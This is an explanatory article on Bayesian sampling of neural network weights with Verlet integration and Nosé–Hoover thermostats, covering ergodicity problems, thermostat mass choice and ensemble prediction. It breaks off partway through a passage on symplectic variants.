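# Sampling neural network weights with thermostatted dynamics and stochastic gradient MCMC

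## Treating a network's loss as an energy

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually searches for one good setting of the weights and discards the rest, but the methods described here keep many settings. They adapt techniques from molecular simulation, treating each weight as a particle and a measure of the network's error as potential energy. A computer then simulates how the particles would move at a chosen temperature. This produces a collection of networks that all fit the data reasonably well but differ in detail, and the user averages their predictions.

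Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, traces this borrowing from physics to two 1950s methods for simulating molecules, one based on random moves and the other on Newton's laws. Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth combined the two in 1987 for calculations in particle physics. Neal was the first to use the combined method in statistics, in his work on neural networks published in 1996.

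### Weights, loss and gradient

A network that sorts pictures into ten classes outputs ten probabilities for each picture, and the loss measures how little probability it gave the correct class. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, which is 0.69 when the probability is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The training loss is the average of this loss over the training pictures, often with an added penalty on large weights.

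The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Ordinary training repeatedly moves every weight a little way down its slope. Computing the gradient on all the training data gives the full-batch gradient, which is exact but slow to compute. On CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 small training pictures, each step has to process all 50,000. A mini-batch of, say, 128 randomly chosen pictures cuts the work by a factor of about 390. The mini-batch gradient is right on average but has a random error, the mini-batch noise, whose variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. Optimisers work well despite this noise. It is a more serious problem for samplers, because random pushes on a particle behave much like heat.

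### The canonical distribution and the Bayesian posterior

Physicists describe a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature $T$ by its canonical distribution. Write $w$ for the full list of weights and $U(w)$ for the potential energy. The canonical distribution is then the probability density

$$P_T(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-U(w)/T},$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the total probability one. (Temperature here has the units of energy, so Boltzmann's constant drops out.) Low-energy settings are more probable, and $T$ fixes by how much. If two settings differ in energy by 2, the better one is about 7.4 times as probable at $T = 1$, about 1.2 times at $T = 10$, and several hundred million times at $T = 0.1$. As $T$ falls to zero, all the probability collapses onto the lowest point of $U$. Ordinary training aims at that point, and the link is quite literal in the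 algorithm of Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*: set the temperature to zero, leave out two refinements, and their sampler becomes a standard optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

Bayesian statistics arrives at the same formula from another direction. It starts with a prior $P(w)$, a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data $D$. The likelihood $P(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the observed answers. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

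$$P(w \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid w)\,P(w)}{P(D)}.$$

Now define the energy as

$$U(w) = -\log P(D \mid w) - \log P(w).$$

Then $e^{-U(w)}$ is the numerator of Bayes' rule and $Z$ at $T = 1$ is the denominator, so the posterior is the canonical distribution at $T = 1$. The terms of $U$ are familiar parts of a training loss. For independent examples, the first term is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the correct answers. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the second is a penalty on squared weights.

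The identity is useful because it lets us sample the weights without computing $P(D)$, an integral over every possible setting of the weights that is intractable for a network of any substantial size. $P(D)$ does not depend on the weights, so it disappears from the gradient of $U$ and cancels from the ratio of two probabilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo uses this to build a random sequence of weight settings, each depending only on the one before. Its rules are chosen so that, in the long run, the sequence visits each region in proportion to its probability.

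Conventions for $U$ and $T$ vary. *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature* (Baldock and Marzari, 2019) applies the temperature only to the likelihood, so the distribution approaches the prior at very high temperatures. Wenzel and colleagues divide all of $U$ by $T$, so raising the temperature flattens the prior too. Other papers, including *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (Zambon, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), define $U$ as a loss averaged over the examples instead of summed. Their $T = 1$ is therefore a different temperature from the Bayesian $T = 1$, and comparing published temperatures requires converting between the two.

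### Momenta and the Hamiltonian

A particle needs a momentum as well as a position. In the simulation each weight $w_i$ therefore gets an artificial momentum $p_i$ and an artificial mass $m_i$. The Hamiltonian is the total energy, kinetic plus potential:

$$H(w,p) = \sum_i \frac{p_i^2}{2m_i} + U(w).$$

The weights follow Newton's equations of motion. Each weight changes at the rate $p_i/m_i$, and its momentum changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of $U$ along that weight. *Simmering* (Babayan, Aliahmadi and van Anders, 2024) treats every weight as a particle moving in one dimension, with the training loss as the potential and the negative gradient, which standard training software already computes, as the force.

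Neal pictures the dynamics for two weights as a frictionless puck sliding over a hilly surface. The puck gains speed going down one slope and loses it climbing the next, so it can cross a rise that would stop plain downhill movement. But its total energy $H$ stays constant, so it can never reach a point where $U$ exceeds $H$, although the canonical distribution gives such points some probability. The sampler therefore has to add and remove energy, either by drawing fresh random momenta from time to time or by using a thermostat, an added variable or force that regulates the kinetic energy.

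It may seem odd to double the number of variables in order to sample the original ones. The justification is short. At temperature $T$ the canonical distribution of positions and momenta together is proportional to $e^{-H/T}$, and since $H$ is a sum, this splits into a product:

$$e^{-H(w,p)/T} = e^{-U(w)/T} \times \prod_i e^{-p_i^2/(2m_iT)}.$$

The weights and the momenta are therefore independent. If we sample $(w,p)$ from the joint distribution and discard $p$, the remaining weights follow $e^{-U/T}$ exactly. Independence is convenient but not essential. Betancourt, in *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017), lets the distribution of the momenta depend on the position (here, the weights), and integrating out the momenta still gives the target distribution.

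The masses do not appear in the factor for $w$, so they don't affect the final distribution of the weights. They do change how fast each weight moves, so a designer can set them for speed or stability. The kinetic energy can also be chosen. According to *Sampling the Funnel* (Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida, 2026), any probability density for the momenta gives a valid algorithm, but nearly everyone uses the Gaussian one above, partly because it makes the motion of the weights between pushes trivial to compute.

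The product formula also gives the rule that thermostats depend on. Each momentum has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $m_iT$, so the average of $p_i^2/(2m_i)$ is $m_iT/(2m_i) = T/2$ for every weight, regardless of its mass or the shape of $U$. A network with a million weights at $T = 1$ should have a kinetic energy of about 500,000. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Sampling Using Stochastic Gradient Thermostats*, point out that a correct simulation must satisfy this condition and that mini-batch noise can break it. The condition is necessary but far from sufficient, because the momenta can have the right average energy even if the weights have not reached all the regions they should.

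A similar calculation shows how a sampled network differs from an optimised one. Suppose that $U$ is quadratic in every direction near a minimum. Each direction then also holds an average potential energy of $T/2$. With a million weights at $T = 1$, the typical $U$ is about 500,000 above the minimum, with a standard deviation of about 700. The minimum is the single most probable point, but practically no sample lands near it because far more weight settings have a higher $U$. Real loss surfaces are not exactly quadratic, so these figures will not carry over, but the general effect does. At any temperature above zero, the sampler settles where the larger number of settings at higher loss balances the lower probability of each one.

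### Predicting with many networks

A sampler's output is a finite list of weight settings $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(S)}$. In machine learning, an ensemble is a finite set of networks like this whose predictions the user combines. For a new input $x$, the ensemble's probability for an answer $y$ is the plain average

$$P(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} P(y \mid x, w^{(s)}).$$

Averaging the predictions of $S$ networks sampled from the posterior approximates the Bayesian prediction, which is an average over all possible networks weighted by their posterior probability. Each prediction then requires $S$ network evaluations instead of one.

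Averaging the predictions of different networks can do better than the best single fit, partly because the training data contain chance features. A flexible network driven to the lowest possible training loss reproduces those features along with the pattern. When networks deviate from the pattern in different ways, averaging partly cancels their deviations. The logarithmic loss adds a small guarantee that the loss of the averaged prediction is never above the average of the individual losses. For example, if two networks give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their losses average 1.20, while their averaged probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

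That guarantee is weaker than it looks, since the better of the two networks had a loss of only 0.11. Averaging protects against picking the worse network when nobody knows beforehand which one that is, but it need not beat the better one. Wenzel and colleagues found two networks for which the posterior average at $T = 1$ predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network. They use this finding to challenge further grounds for optimism about averaging: theorems for some simpler models, long experience with averaged predictions in classical statistics, and the good record of averages over separately trained deep networks.

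An ensemble improves predictions and also shows how far to trust each one. Suppose an ensemble's average prediction for a handwritten digit is split evenly between "4" and "9". Perhaps every network gave roughly even odds because the pen stroke is ambiguous. Or perhaps half the networks were almost sure of a 4 and the other half almost sure of a 9, because the training data contained nothing like this digit. The average is the same in both cases, but the individual networks' predictions distinguish them.

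The ambiguous stroke is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. The disagreement between networks is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which weights are right. If the precision of the measurements stays fixed, a condition specified in *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025), more training data reduces the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part. A sharper scan, however, might show whether the digit is a 4 or a 9. A single network can express only aleatoric uncertainty because it represents one hypothesis about the data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) attributes epistemic uncertainty to the posterior over hypotheses. The formulas for measuring the two kinds separately from an ensemble's spread have their own difficulties.

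The spread of a posterior over weights matters for epistemic uncertainty when it changes the network's predictions. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, that a wide posterior for a weight means many of its values are plausible and a narrow one means high certainty. But swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes many weights without changing any prediction, so a neural network's posterior can be very wide in ways that don't affect its outputs.

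### Two words with two meanings

The word "ensemble" has different meanings in physics and machine learning. In physics, a canonical ensemble is the idealised and usually infinite collection of all states that a system at fixed temperature might occupy, with their canonical probabilities. In machine learning, an ensemble is a finite set of networks, which is at best a sample from the canonical ensemble. Babayan and colleagues use the word in both senses within one paper.

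"Chain" is more confusing, because both of its meanings can apply to a single program. A Markov chain is the sequence of weight settings that a sampler produces, so "ten chains" means ten separate runs. A Nosé–Hoover chain is a thermostat made of a row of artificial variables, in which the first exchanges energy with the weights and each of the others regulates its neighbour. A Nosé–Hoover chain with ten variables is still part of only one run. "Trajectory" is a safer word for the sequence of weights from one run.

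### Four ways to collect the networks

Researchers disagree about how best to obtain an ensemble, and not all of them try to sample the posterior. Babayan and colleagues run thermostatted dynamics with full-batch gradients at a small fixed temperature, and claim that the resulting "good enough" weights generalise better than those from leading optimisers.

Supporters of mini-batch sampling reply that full-batch gradients require too much computation on realistic datasets. Zambon and colleagues claim that a sampler can control mini-batch noise well enough to approximate the same canonical distribution in networks of more than a million weights. Their method belongs to a family that began with Welling and Teh's stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics and includes the thermostat of Ding and colleagues, which adapts to noise of unknown size.

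Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue for starting short sampling runs from networks that an optimiser has already trained. They claim that these runs take about as much computation as the training and give better predictions and uncertainty estimates than optimisation alone.

The remaining option, a deep ensemble, uses no sampler. It consists of several networks trained separately from different random starts. Proponents claim that networks trained this way reach different good solutions, and that their disagreement already measures epistemic uncertainty well. Sommer and Rügamer accept deep ensembles as a strong baseline but object that they approximate the posterior only in special cases.

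## How Verlet integration and Nosé–Hoover thermostats generate sequences of weights

Newton's equations give the rate of change of each weight and each momentum. A program uses a rule called an integrator to turn these rates into finite steps. Molecular simulation mostly uses one integrator, called Verlet or leapfrog, and the thermostat is added to it.

### Kick, drift, kick

Let $h$ be the step size and $n$ the number of the step. One step of velocity Verlet is

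$$
\begin{aligned}
p_{n+1/2} &= p_n - \tfrac{h}{2}\,\nabla U(w_n),\\
w_{n+1} &= w_n + h\,p_{n+1/2}/m,\\
p_{n+1} &= p_{n+1/2} - \tfrac{h}{2}\,\nabla U(w_{n+1}),
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\nabla U$ is the gradient and each weight uses its own mass. The momenta get half a kick from the gradient, the weights drift for a full step, and the momenta get the other half of the kick from the gradient at the new weights. The next step starts with that same gradient, so each step needs only one new gradient computation, as in ordinary training.

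The closing half-kick of one step and the opening half-kick of the next use the same gradient, so a program can merge them:

$$p_{n+1/2} = p_{n-1/2} - h\,\nabla U(w_n), \qquad w_{n+1} = w_n + h\,p_{n+1/2}/m.$$

This is the staggered leapfrog scheme. It produces exactly the same weights as velocity Verlet and differs only in recording the momenta at times halfway between those of the weights. Neal uses the name "leapfrog" for the unmerged version. *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method* (Hairer, Lubich and Wanner, 2003) traces the scheme back through Verlet's molecular simulations of 1967 and Störmer's calculations of the aurora in 1907 to a proof in Newton's *Principia*.

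Verlet integration is popular because it has two properties that hold exactly at any step size. It is time-reversible, so reversing every momentum and running the same number of steps takes the weights back along their path to the start. It also preserves volume in the space of weights and momenta. A kick shifts each point's momentum by an amount that depends only on its weights, and a drift shifts its weights by an amount that depends only on its momentum. Both shifts are shears, which change the shape of a region but not its volume. Verlet steps are also symplectic, a stronger condition under which the signed areas of a two-dimensional surface's projections onto the planes $(w_i, p_i)$ have a constant sum.

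### The nearby energy that stays constant

The value of these properties shows up in the simplest possible example, one weight with $U = w^2/2$ and mass 1. The exact motion is a circle in the plane of $w$ and $p$. Euler's method, the most obvious integrator, computes both updates from the old values:

$$w_{n+1} = w_n + h\,p_n, \qquad p_{n+1} = p_n - h\,w_n.$$

Squaring and adding gives $w_{n+1}^2 + p_{n+1}^2 = (1+h^2)(w_n^2 + p_n^2)$. With $h = 0.1$, the energy grows by a factor of 1.01 per step, or about 21,000 after 1,000 steps. With $h = 0.01$, it still grows by a factor of 2.7 over the same simulated time, which takes ten times as many steps.

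Verlet integration does not conserve the true energy exactly either. In this example, however, it exactly conserves a slightly different energy,

$$\tilde H = \frac{p^2}{2} + \Big(1 - \frac{h^2}{4}\Big)\frac{w^2}{2},$$

as one can check by substituting the three updates. Start at rest at $w = 1$ with $h = 0.1$. The true energy is $\tilde H$ plus $h^2w^2/8$, so it moves between 0.5 and 0.49875, a range of 0.25%, however long the run lasts.

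For a general $U$, no such exact formula is available. Hairer and colleagues explain the good behaviour by backward error analysis, which involves finding a modified differential equation whose exact solution nearly coincides with the computed steps. For Verlet integration, this modified equation has its own energy, usually called the shadow energy, which differs from $H$ by an amount proportional to $h^2$. The computed trajectory stays close to a surface of constant shadow energy for a very long time, so its true energy oscillates but hardly drifts. The order of accuracy alone does not guarantee this. Hairer and colleagues simulate a planet's orbit with Verlet and with a method of Runge's that has the same order and takes an identical first step, but the orbit computed with Runge's method deteriorates badly as the run gets longer.

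### How large a step the loss allows

The oscillator also gives the limit on the step size. At $h = 2$ the coefficient $1 - h^2/4$ reaches zero, and beyond that the curves of constant $\tilde H$ are no longer closed, so the weight can run off to infinity. In general, a direction in which $U$ has curvature (second derivative) $\lambda$ oscillates at the frequency $\omega = \sqrt{\lambda/m}$, and Verlet integration is stable only if

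$$h\,\omega < 2.$$

Neal gives an example with two strongly correlated variables, whose joint distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.22 in its narrowest direction. The trajectory becomes unstable at a step size of 0.45, about twice that standard deviation, even though the distribution is several times wider in the other direction.

In a network, the loss's sharpest curvature therefore limits the step size for every weight. Suppose that with unit masses the curvatures range from 400 down to 0.01. The sharpest direction requires a step below 0.1, while one oscillation in the flattest takes about 63 units of time, or at least 630 gradient computations. Heavier masses in the sharp directions would even out the frequencies without changing the distribution of the weights, but the designer would need to know which directions are sharp. Defining $U$ as the sum of the loss over 50,000 examples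 instead of the average multiplies every curvature by 50,000 and shrinks the largest stable step by a factor of about 224.

The condition $h\omega < 2$ matches the standard stability limit for gradient descent. A single velocity Verlet step from rest moves the weights by $-\tfrac{h^2}{2m}\nabla U$, which is a gradient-descent step with learning rate $h^2/(2m)$. The condition is equivalent to keeping this learning rate below $2/\lambda$.

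A stable step may still be too large for accurate sampling. If the program draws a fresh momentum from the correct Gaussian between Verlet steps, the oscillator's long-run distribution is $e^{-\tilde H/T}$ rather than $e^{-H/T}$. This makes the variance of $w$ too large by a factor of $1/(1 - h^2\omega^2/4)$, an error of 0.25% at $h\omega = 0.1$ and 33% at $h\omega = 1$. HMC removes this error with an accept-or-reject test. Thermostatted runs without the test keep a similar error, which is largest in the sharpest directions.

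### Why constant energy is not enough

Even a perfect integrator would keep the trajectory on one surface of constant $H$. The oscillator that starts at rest at $w = 1$ shows how much the resulting distribution of weights can differ from $e^{-U/T}$. It follows $w = \cos t$ and moves slowly near its turning points, so it spends 29% of its time with $|w|$ above 0.9. The canonical distribution at $T = 1$ is a bell curve that peaks at zero and has 32% of its probability beyond $|w| = 1$, where this trajectory never goes.

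With many weights, the mismatch in energy is less serious. For a million quadratic directions, the canonical distribution of $H$ has a standard deviation of only 0.1% of its mean, so a constant-energy run at the right energy could come close to canonical sampling. But the user chooses a temperature and rarely knows the corresponding energy in advance. The energy also has to spread among the directions in the right proportions, and independent oscillators never exchange energy. A thermostat removes the need to choose the energy, but it may not spread the energy properly.

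### Nosé's extra variable and Hoover's friction

In 1984 Shuichi Nosé found a way to get canonical sampling out of constant-energy motion. He added one variable $s > 0$ with its own momentum $p_s$ and mass $Q$, and simulated the enlarged system with the Hamiltonian

$$H_{\text{Nosé}} = \sum_{i=1}^N \frac{p_i^2}{2m_i s^2} + U(w) + \frac{p_s^2}{2Q} + (N+1)\,T\ln s.$$

The enlarged system keeps its total energy $E$ constant, but the weights and their physical momenta, $p_i/s$, can trade energy with $s$.

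The logarithmic term in the energy gives the weights and physical momenta a canonical distribution. If their energy is $H$ and the total energy is $E$, then $\ln s$ must equal $(E - H - p_s^2/2Q)/((N+1)T)$. A given range of each physical momentum corresponds to a range $s$ times as wide in Nosé's variables, so the $N$ momenta contribute a factor $s^N$. The constraint on the total energy contributes one more factor of $s$. A state's probability is therefore proportional to $s^{N+1}$, which equals $e^{(E - H - p_s^2/2Q)/T}$. Integrating over $p_s$ leaves the canonical factor $e^{-H/T}$. The argument assumes that the enlarged system visits all the states with energy $E$.

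Nosé's clock is awkward, however, because equal steps of his time variable are unequal steps of physical time. In 1985 William Hoover rewrote the equations in physical time and found that $s$ was no longer needed. What remains is a single friction variable $\zeta$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{dw_i}{dt} &= \frac{p_i}{m_i}, \qquad \frac{dp_i}{dt} = -\frac{\partial U}{\partial w_i} - \zeta\,p_i,\\
\frac{d\zeta}{dt} &= \frac{1}{Q}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{p_i^2}{m_i} - NT\Big).
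\end{aligned}
$$

The last equation is a feedback loop. The sum is twice the kinetic energy, and its average should be $NT$. $\zeta$ rises when the weights move too fast and falls when they move too slowly. A positive $\zeta$ acts as friction on every momentum, and a negative $\zeta$ speeds the weights up. The mass $Q$ sets how quickly $\zeta$ responds.

To prove that the canonical distribution survives this motion, consider a small cloud of points in the space of $w$, $p$ and $\zeta$. Friction shrinks each of the $N$ momentum directions at the rate $\zeta$, so the cloud's volume shrinks at the rate $N\zeta$. A distribution stays unchanged only if its density rises along the trajectory at the same rate. Try

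$$f(w,p,\zeta) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\Big[H(w,p) + \frac{Q\zeta^2}{2}\Big]\Big).$$

Friction changes $H$ at the rate $-\zeta\sum p_i^2/m_i$, and the feedback equation makes $Q\zeta^2/2$ change at the rate $\zeta(\sum p_i^2/m_i - NT)$. Their sum therefore changes at the rate $-NT\zeta$, so $\ln f$ rises at the rate $N\zeta$, as required. Integrating $f$ over $\zeta$ and $p$ leaves a density proportional to $e^{-U/T}$.

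The same calculation resolves a discrepancy between published versions of the feedback equation. *Thermostats in Molecular dynamics*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture notes, counts the thermostat as an extra degree of freedom and uses $3N+1$ for $N$ particles in three dimensions. *Ergodicity of a Time-Reversibly Thermostated Harmonic Oscillator* (Hoover and Hoover, 2014) leaves it out. Nosé's own equations require the extra degree of freedom, but the equations in physical time do not. Using $N+1$ for $N$ weights would make the sampled temperature too high by a factor of $(N+1)/N$, which is negligible for a million weights but doubles the temperature for one.

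### A trajectory that never leaves its torus

The proof shows that a population of simulations that starts in the canonical distribution stays in it. A user normally runs one simulation, and its time averages are correct only if the motion is ergodic, meaning that a single trajectory eventually spends time in every region in proportion to its probability. Hoover noticed in 1985 that the motion of a single thermostatted harmonic oscillator is not ergodic.

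Hoover, Sprott and Patra (2015), in *Deterministic Time-Reversible Thermostats*, measured how often the Nosé–Hoover thermostat fails on an oscillator with $T = Q = 1$. They drew 10,000 starting points from the correct distribution and followed each for 50,000 units of time. In 9,443 cases the motion was regular, winding forever around a torus (a doughnut-shaped surface). The other 557, about 6%, were chaotic. A single trajectory would therefore most likely sample only a small part of the plane.

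For large $Q$ there is a proof. Legoll, Luskin and Moeckel (2006), in *Non-ergodicity of the Nosé-Hoover Thermostatted Harmonic Oscillator*, start from the fact that a heavy thermostat changes slowly, so that one can average over the oscillator's fast cycles. The averaged motion has only two variables, the oscillator's energy $\tau$ and a rescaled friction $\alpha$, and it conserves the quantity

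$$G = \tau - \ln\tau + \tfrac12\alpha^2 - 1.$$

The curves of constant $G$ are closed loops around the point $\tau = 1$, $\alpha = 0$. The true motion differs from the averaged motion by a small perturbation. KAM theory, a body of results on perturbed regular motion, guarantees that many of the corresponding tori survive when the perturbation is small enough. No trajectory can cross a surviving torus, so the oscillator's energy stays between fixed limits forever. The proof does not cover $Q = 1$, but Legoll and colleagues found a starting point at that value whose trajectory covered only part of a ring in the $(w,p)$ plane after 50 million steps.

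The usual temperature check cannot detect this failure. On a torus $\zeta$ stays bounded, so its average rate of change over a long run must be zero. The feedback equation then forces the average kinetic energy to equal $NT/2$, even if the trajectory never visits most of the distribution.

Results for an oscillator may not carry over to a network. *Temperature and its control in molecular dynamics simulations* (2020) reports that the Nosé–Hoover thermostat performs well in large systems, and attributes this to the enormous time such systems take to return near an earlier state. Chaos in the system itself also helps. In *Ergodicity of the Nosé-Hoover method*, plain Nosé–Hoover dynamics produced a canonical energy distribution for just two variables with the potential $w_1^2w_2^2/2$, whose motion is chaotic.

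Even large systems can be non-ergodic, however. *On ergodicity for multi-dimensional harmonic oscillator systems with Nose-Hoover type thermostat* (2020) proves that any number of identical oscillators under one thermostat is non-ergodic because of the system's symmetry. With equal curvatures and masses, the force always points along $w$ and the friction along $p$. Both vectors therefore stay in the plane that contains their initial values, so a thousand identical oscillators explore only two of their thousand dimensions. *Non-ergodicity of Nosé-Hoover dynamics* (Legoll, Luskin and Moeckel, 2008) also found that some multidimensional systems with a heavy thermostat have many nearly conserved quantities, which implies either non-ergodic motion or very slow exploration.

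A network can contain something close to the identical oscillators. Suppose a hidden unit outputs zero on every training example, as a ReLU unit can. The data then exert no force on its incoming weights, and a Gaussian prior with the same width for every weight pulls each of them towards zero with the same stiffness. As long as the unit stays inactive, those weights move in a plane. This is a reason to check for trapped directions, but it doesn't prove that thermostatted networks fail, because most of a network's loss surface is much less symmetric.

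### Nosé–Hoover chains

In 1992 Glenn Martyna, Michael Klein and Mark Tuckerman proposed a repair based on the stationary distribution above. That distribution is Gaussian in $\zeta$, with variance $T/Q$, so $\zeta$ has a "kinetic energy" $Q\zeta^2/2$ that should average $T/2$, just like a momentum's. On a torus it need not fluctuate that way. They therefore gave the friction variable a thermostat of its own, gave that one another, and so on. For a chain of $M$ variables the weights follow the equations above with $\zeta_1$ as the friction, and

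$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{d\zeta_1}{dt} &= \frac{1}{Q_1}\Big(\sum_i \frac{p_i^2}{m_i} - NT\Big) - \zeta_2\zeta_1,\\
\frac{d\zeta_j}{dt} &= \frac{1}{Q_j}\big(Q_{j-1}\zeta_{j-1}^2 - T\big) - \zeta_{j+1}\zeta_j, \qquad 1 < j < M,\\
\frac{d\zeta_M}{dt} &= \frac{1}{Q_M}\big(Q_{M-1}\zeta_{M-1}^2 - T\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The cloud argument carries over, and the invariant distribution is $e^{-H/T}$ times an independent Gaussian for each $\zeta_j$.

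Studies disagree on whether a chain makes even one oscillator ergodic. Legoll and colleagues tested a chain of two thermostats and found many trapped trajectories with both thermostat masses at 10, but none with both at 1. In the latter case, over runs of up to a billion steps, the error shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps, as expected from random sampling. In *Non-Ergodicity of Nose-Hoover chain thermostat in computationally achievable time*, Patra and Bhattacharya (2014) ran 200 billion steps and reported two holes in the four-dimensional space of $w$, $p$, $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ that the trajectory never entered. They also showed that when $Q_2$ is much smaller than $Q_1$, the second variable fluctuates so fast that its effect averages out, so the chain behaves like the plain thermostat and has the same problems.

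Hoover and Hoover suspected that the holes were regions the trajectory visits only rarely, and offered a $500 prize for the most convincing answer. The next year Hoover and colleagues, now including Patra, followed a million random starts for a million steps each, with all thermostat masses equal to 1. All million trajectories were chaotic, and neighbouring trajectories separated at a rate consistent with a single value. The averages of $p^2$, $p^4$ and $p^6$ matched the Gaussian values of 1, 3 and 15 to about five figures. This is strong numerical evidence for those masses, though not a proof. It does not cover Legoll's trapped trajectories at larger masses or the identical oscillators. A chain still acts on the weights only through friction along $p$, so it cannot push them out of their plane.

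### One full step in code

JAX MD (2019), an open-source library for molecular dynamics, wraps a chain around velocity Verlet. It advances the chain for half a step, takes an ordinary Verlet step, and advances the chain for another half step. For a chain of two, write $\kappa = \sum p_i^2/m_i$. The whole step is then:

1. Update the end of the chain: $\zeta_2 \leftarrow \zeta_2 + \frac{h}{4}\,(Q_1\zeta_1^2 - T)/Q_2$.
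2. Update the friction on the weights: $\zeta_1 \leftarrow e^{-h\zeta_2/8}\big[e^{-h\zeta_2/8}\,\zeta_1 + \frac{h}{4}\,(\kappa - NT)/Q_1\big]$.
3. Scale every momentum: $p_i \leftarrow e^{-h\zeta_1/2}\,p_i$. Then recompute $\kappa$, and advance two bookkeeping variables by $\eta_j \leftarrow \eta_j + \frac{h}{2}\zeta_j$.
4. Repeat operation 2 with the new $\kappa$, then operation 1 with the new $\zeta_1$.
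5. Take one velocity Verlet step: half-kick, drift, new gradient, half-kick.
6. Recompute $\kappa$ and repeat operations 1 to 4.

The exponentials come from solving the friction equations exactly. While $\zeta_1$ is held fixed, $dp/dt = -\zeta_1p$ has the solution $p\,e^{-\zeta_1t}$, so the momentum never changes sign, however strong the friction. The order of operations is the same forwards and backwards, which makes the whole step time-reversible. Babayan and colleagues use a variant that has the same kind of exponential factors and updates the odd-numbered and even-numbered chain variables at alternating half steps.

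The bookkeeping variables have no influence on the weights. They are there to compute the extended energy

$$E_{\text{ext}} = H(w,p) + \sum_{j=1}^M \frac{Q_j\zeta_j^2}{2} + NT\eta_1 + T\sum_{j=2}^M \eta_j, \qquad \frac{d\eta_j}{dt} = \zeta_j,$$

which the exact equations keep constant while $H$ itself fluctuates. JAX MD supplies a function for this quantity mainly for debugging. In a correct program with full-batch gradients and a small enough step, $E_{\text{ext}}$ should wobble without drifting, and halving the step should cut the wobble to about a quarter. A steady drift points to a coding error, an inexact gradient or too large a step. A flat line does not show that the sampling is right, since a trajectory trapped on a torus conserves $E_{\text{ext}}$ just as well. Nor does it catch a wrong count of $N$ that appears in both the feedback equation and the formula for $E_{\text{ext}}$.

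### Choosing the thermostat's mass

A feedback loop of this kind oscillates at a frequency of its own. Suppose the kinetic energy is slightly off target, so that $\kappa = NT + \delta$. Friction changes $\kappa$ at the rate $-2\zeta\kappa$, which is about $-2NT\zeta$ near the target. Ignoring for the moment any exchange with the potential energy, the plain thermostat obeys

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = -2NT\,\zeta, \qquad \frac{d\zeta}{dt} = \frac{\delta}{Q}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d^2\zeta}{dt^2} = -\frac{2NT}{Q}\,\zeta.$$

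This is an oscillator with $\omega^2 = 2NT/Q$. The approximation suits a thermostat that is fast compared with the weights. If the thermostat is slow, each change in energy has time to spread between kinetic and potential energy, and for a quadratic $U$ this gives $\omega^2 = NT/Q$. That agrees with Legoll's averaged equations for one oscillator at $T = 1$, whose solutions oscillate at frequency $1/\sqrt Q$ near equilibrium.

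To keep the frequency fixed, $Q$ must therefore grow in proportion to both the number of weights and the temperature. A value copied from a small network can be far too small for a large one. With a million weights, $T = 1$ and $Q = 1$, the thermostat's frequency is about 1,400. At a step of 0.01, $h\omega$ is 14, which is far too large for the program to follow the oscillation. JAX MD avoids this by taking a timescale $\tau$ instead of a mass, and setting $Q_1 = NT\tau^2$ and every other $Q_j = T\tau^2$. The later masses do not contain $N$ because each of those variables regulates only one other variable. By default $\tau$ is 100 steps, so in this example $\tau = 1$, $Q_1 = 1{,}000{,}000$ and every other $Q_j = 1$.

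If the mass is too large, the thermostat corrects the temperature slowly, and the oscillator shows the trapping that Legoll and colleagues proved. According to JAX MD, performance can also depend strongly on $\tau$. JAX MD can divide the chain's part of a step into several smaller ones, which adds little computation because the smaller steps need no new gradients. Q-Chem's *Thermostats*, a manual page for a quantum-chemistry program, gives 3 to 6 as the typical chain length.

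### Reversible and measure-preserving, but not symplectic

Babayan and colleagues call their integration symplectic and describe the extended energy as the Hamiltonian from which the equations of motion follow, but both statements are imprecise. Under Hamilton's equations, each momentum would change at a rate equal to minus the derivative of $E_{\text{ext}}$ with respect to the matching position. The weights would then have no friction, and the first thermostat variable would feel a constant force of $-NT$ with no feedback from the kinetic energy. The actual equations also shrink volume whenever $\zeta_1$ is positive, whereas Hamiltonian motion in these variables would preserve it. Legoll and colleagues state that the Nosé–Hoover system is not Hamiltonian.

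The dynamics are time-reversible and preserve a measure, which is ordinary volume multiplied by $e^{N\eta_1 + \eta_2 + \dots + \eta_M}$. When friction shrinks the momenta by some factor, $\eta_1$ rises by just enough to compensate. This compensation is exact for both the continuous equations and the discrete step above. However, the discrete step conserves $E_{\text{ext}}$ only approximately, so its samples still carry an error from the finite step size.

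A symplectic version does exist. Bond, Leimkuhler and Laird multiplied Nosé's Hamiltonian, less its initial value $H_0$, by $s$:

$$H_{\text{NP}} = s\,(H_{\text{Nosé}} - H_0),$$

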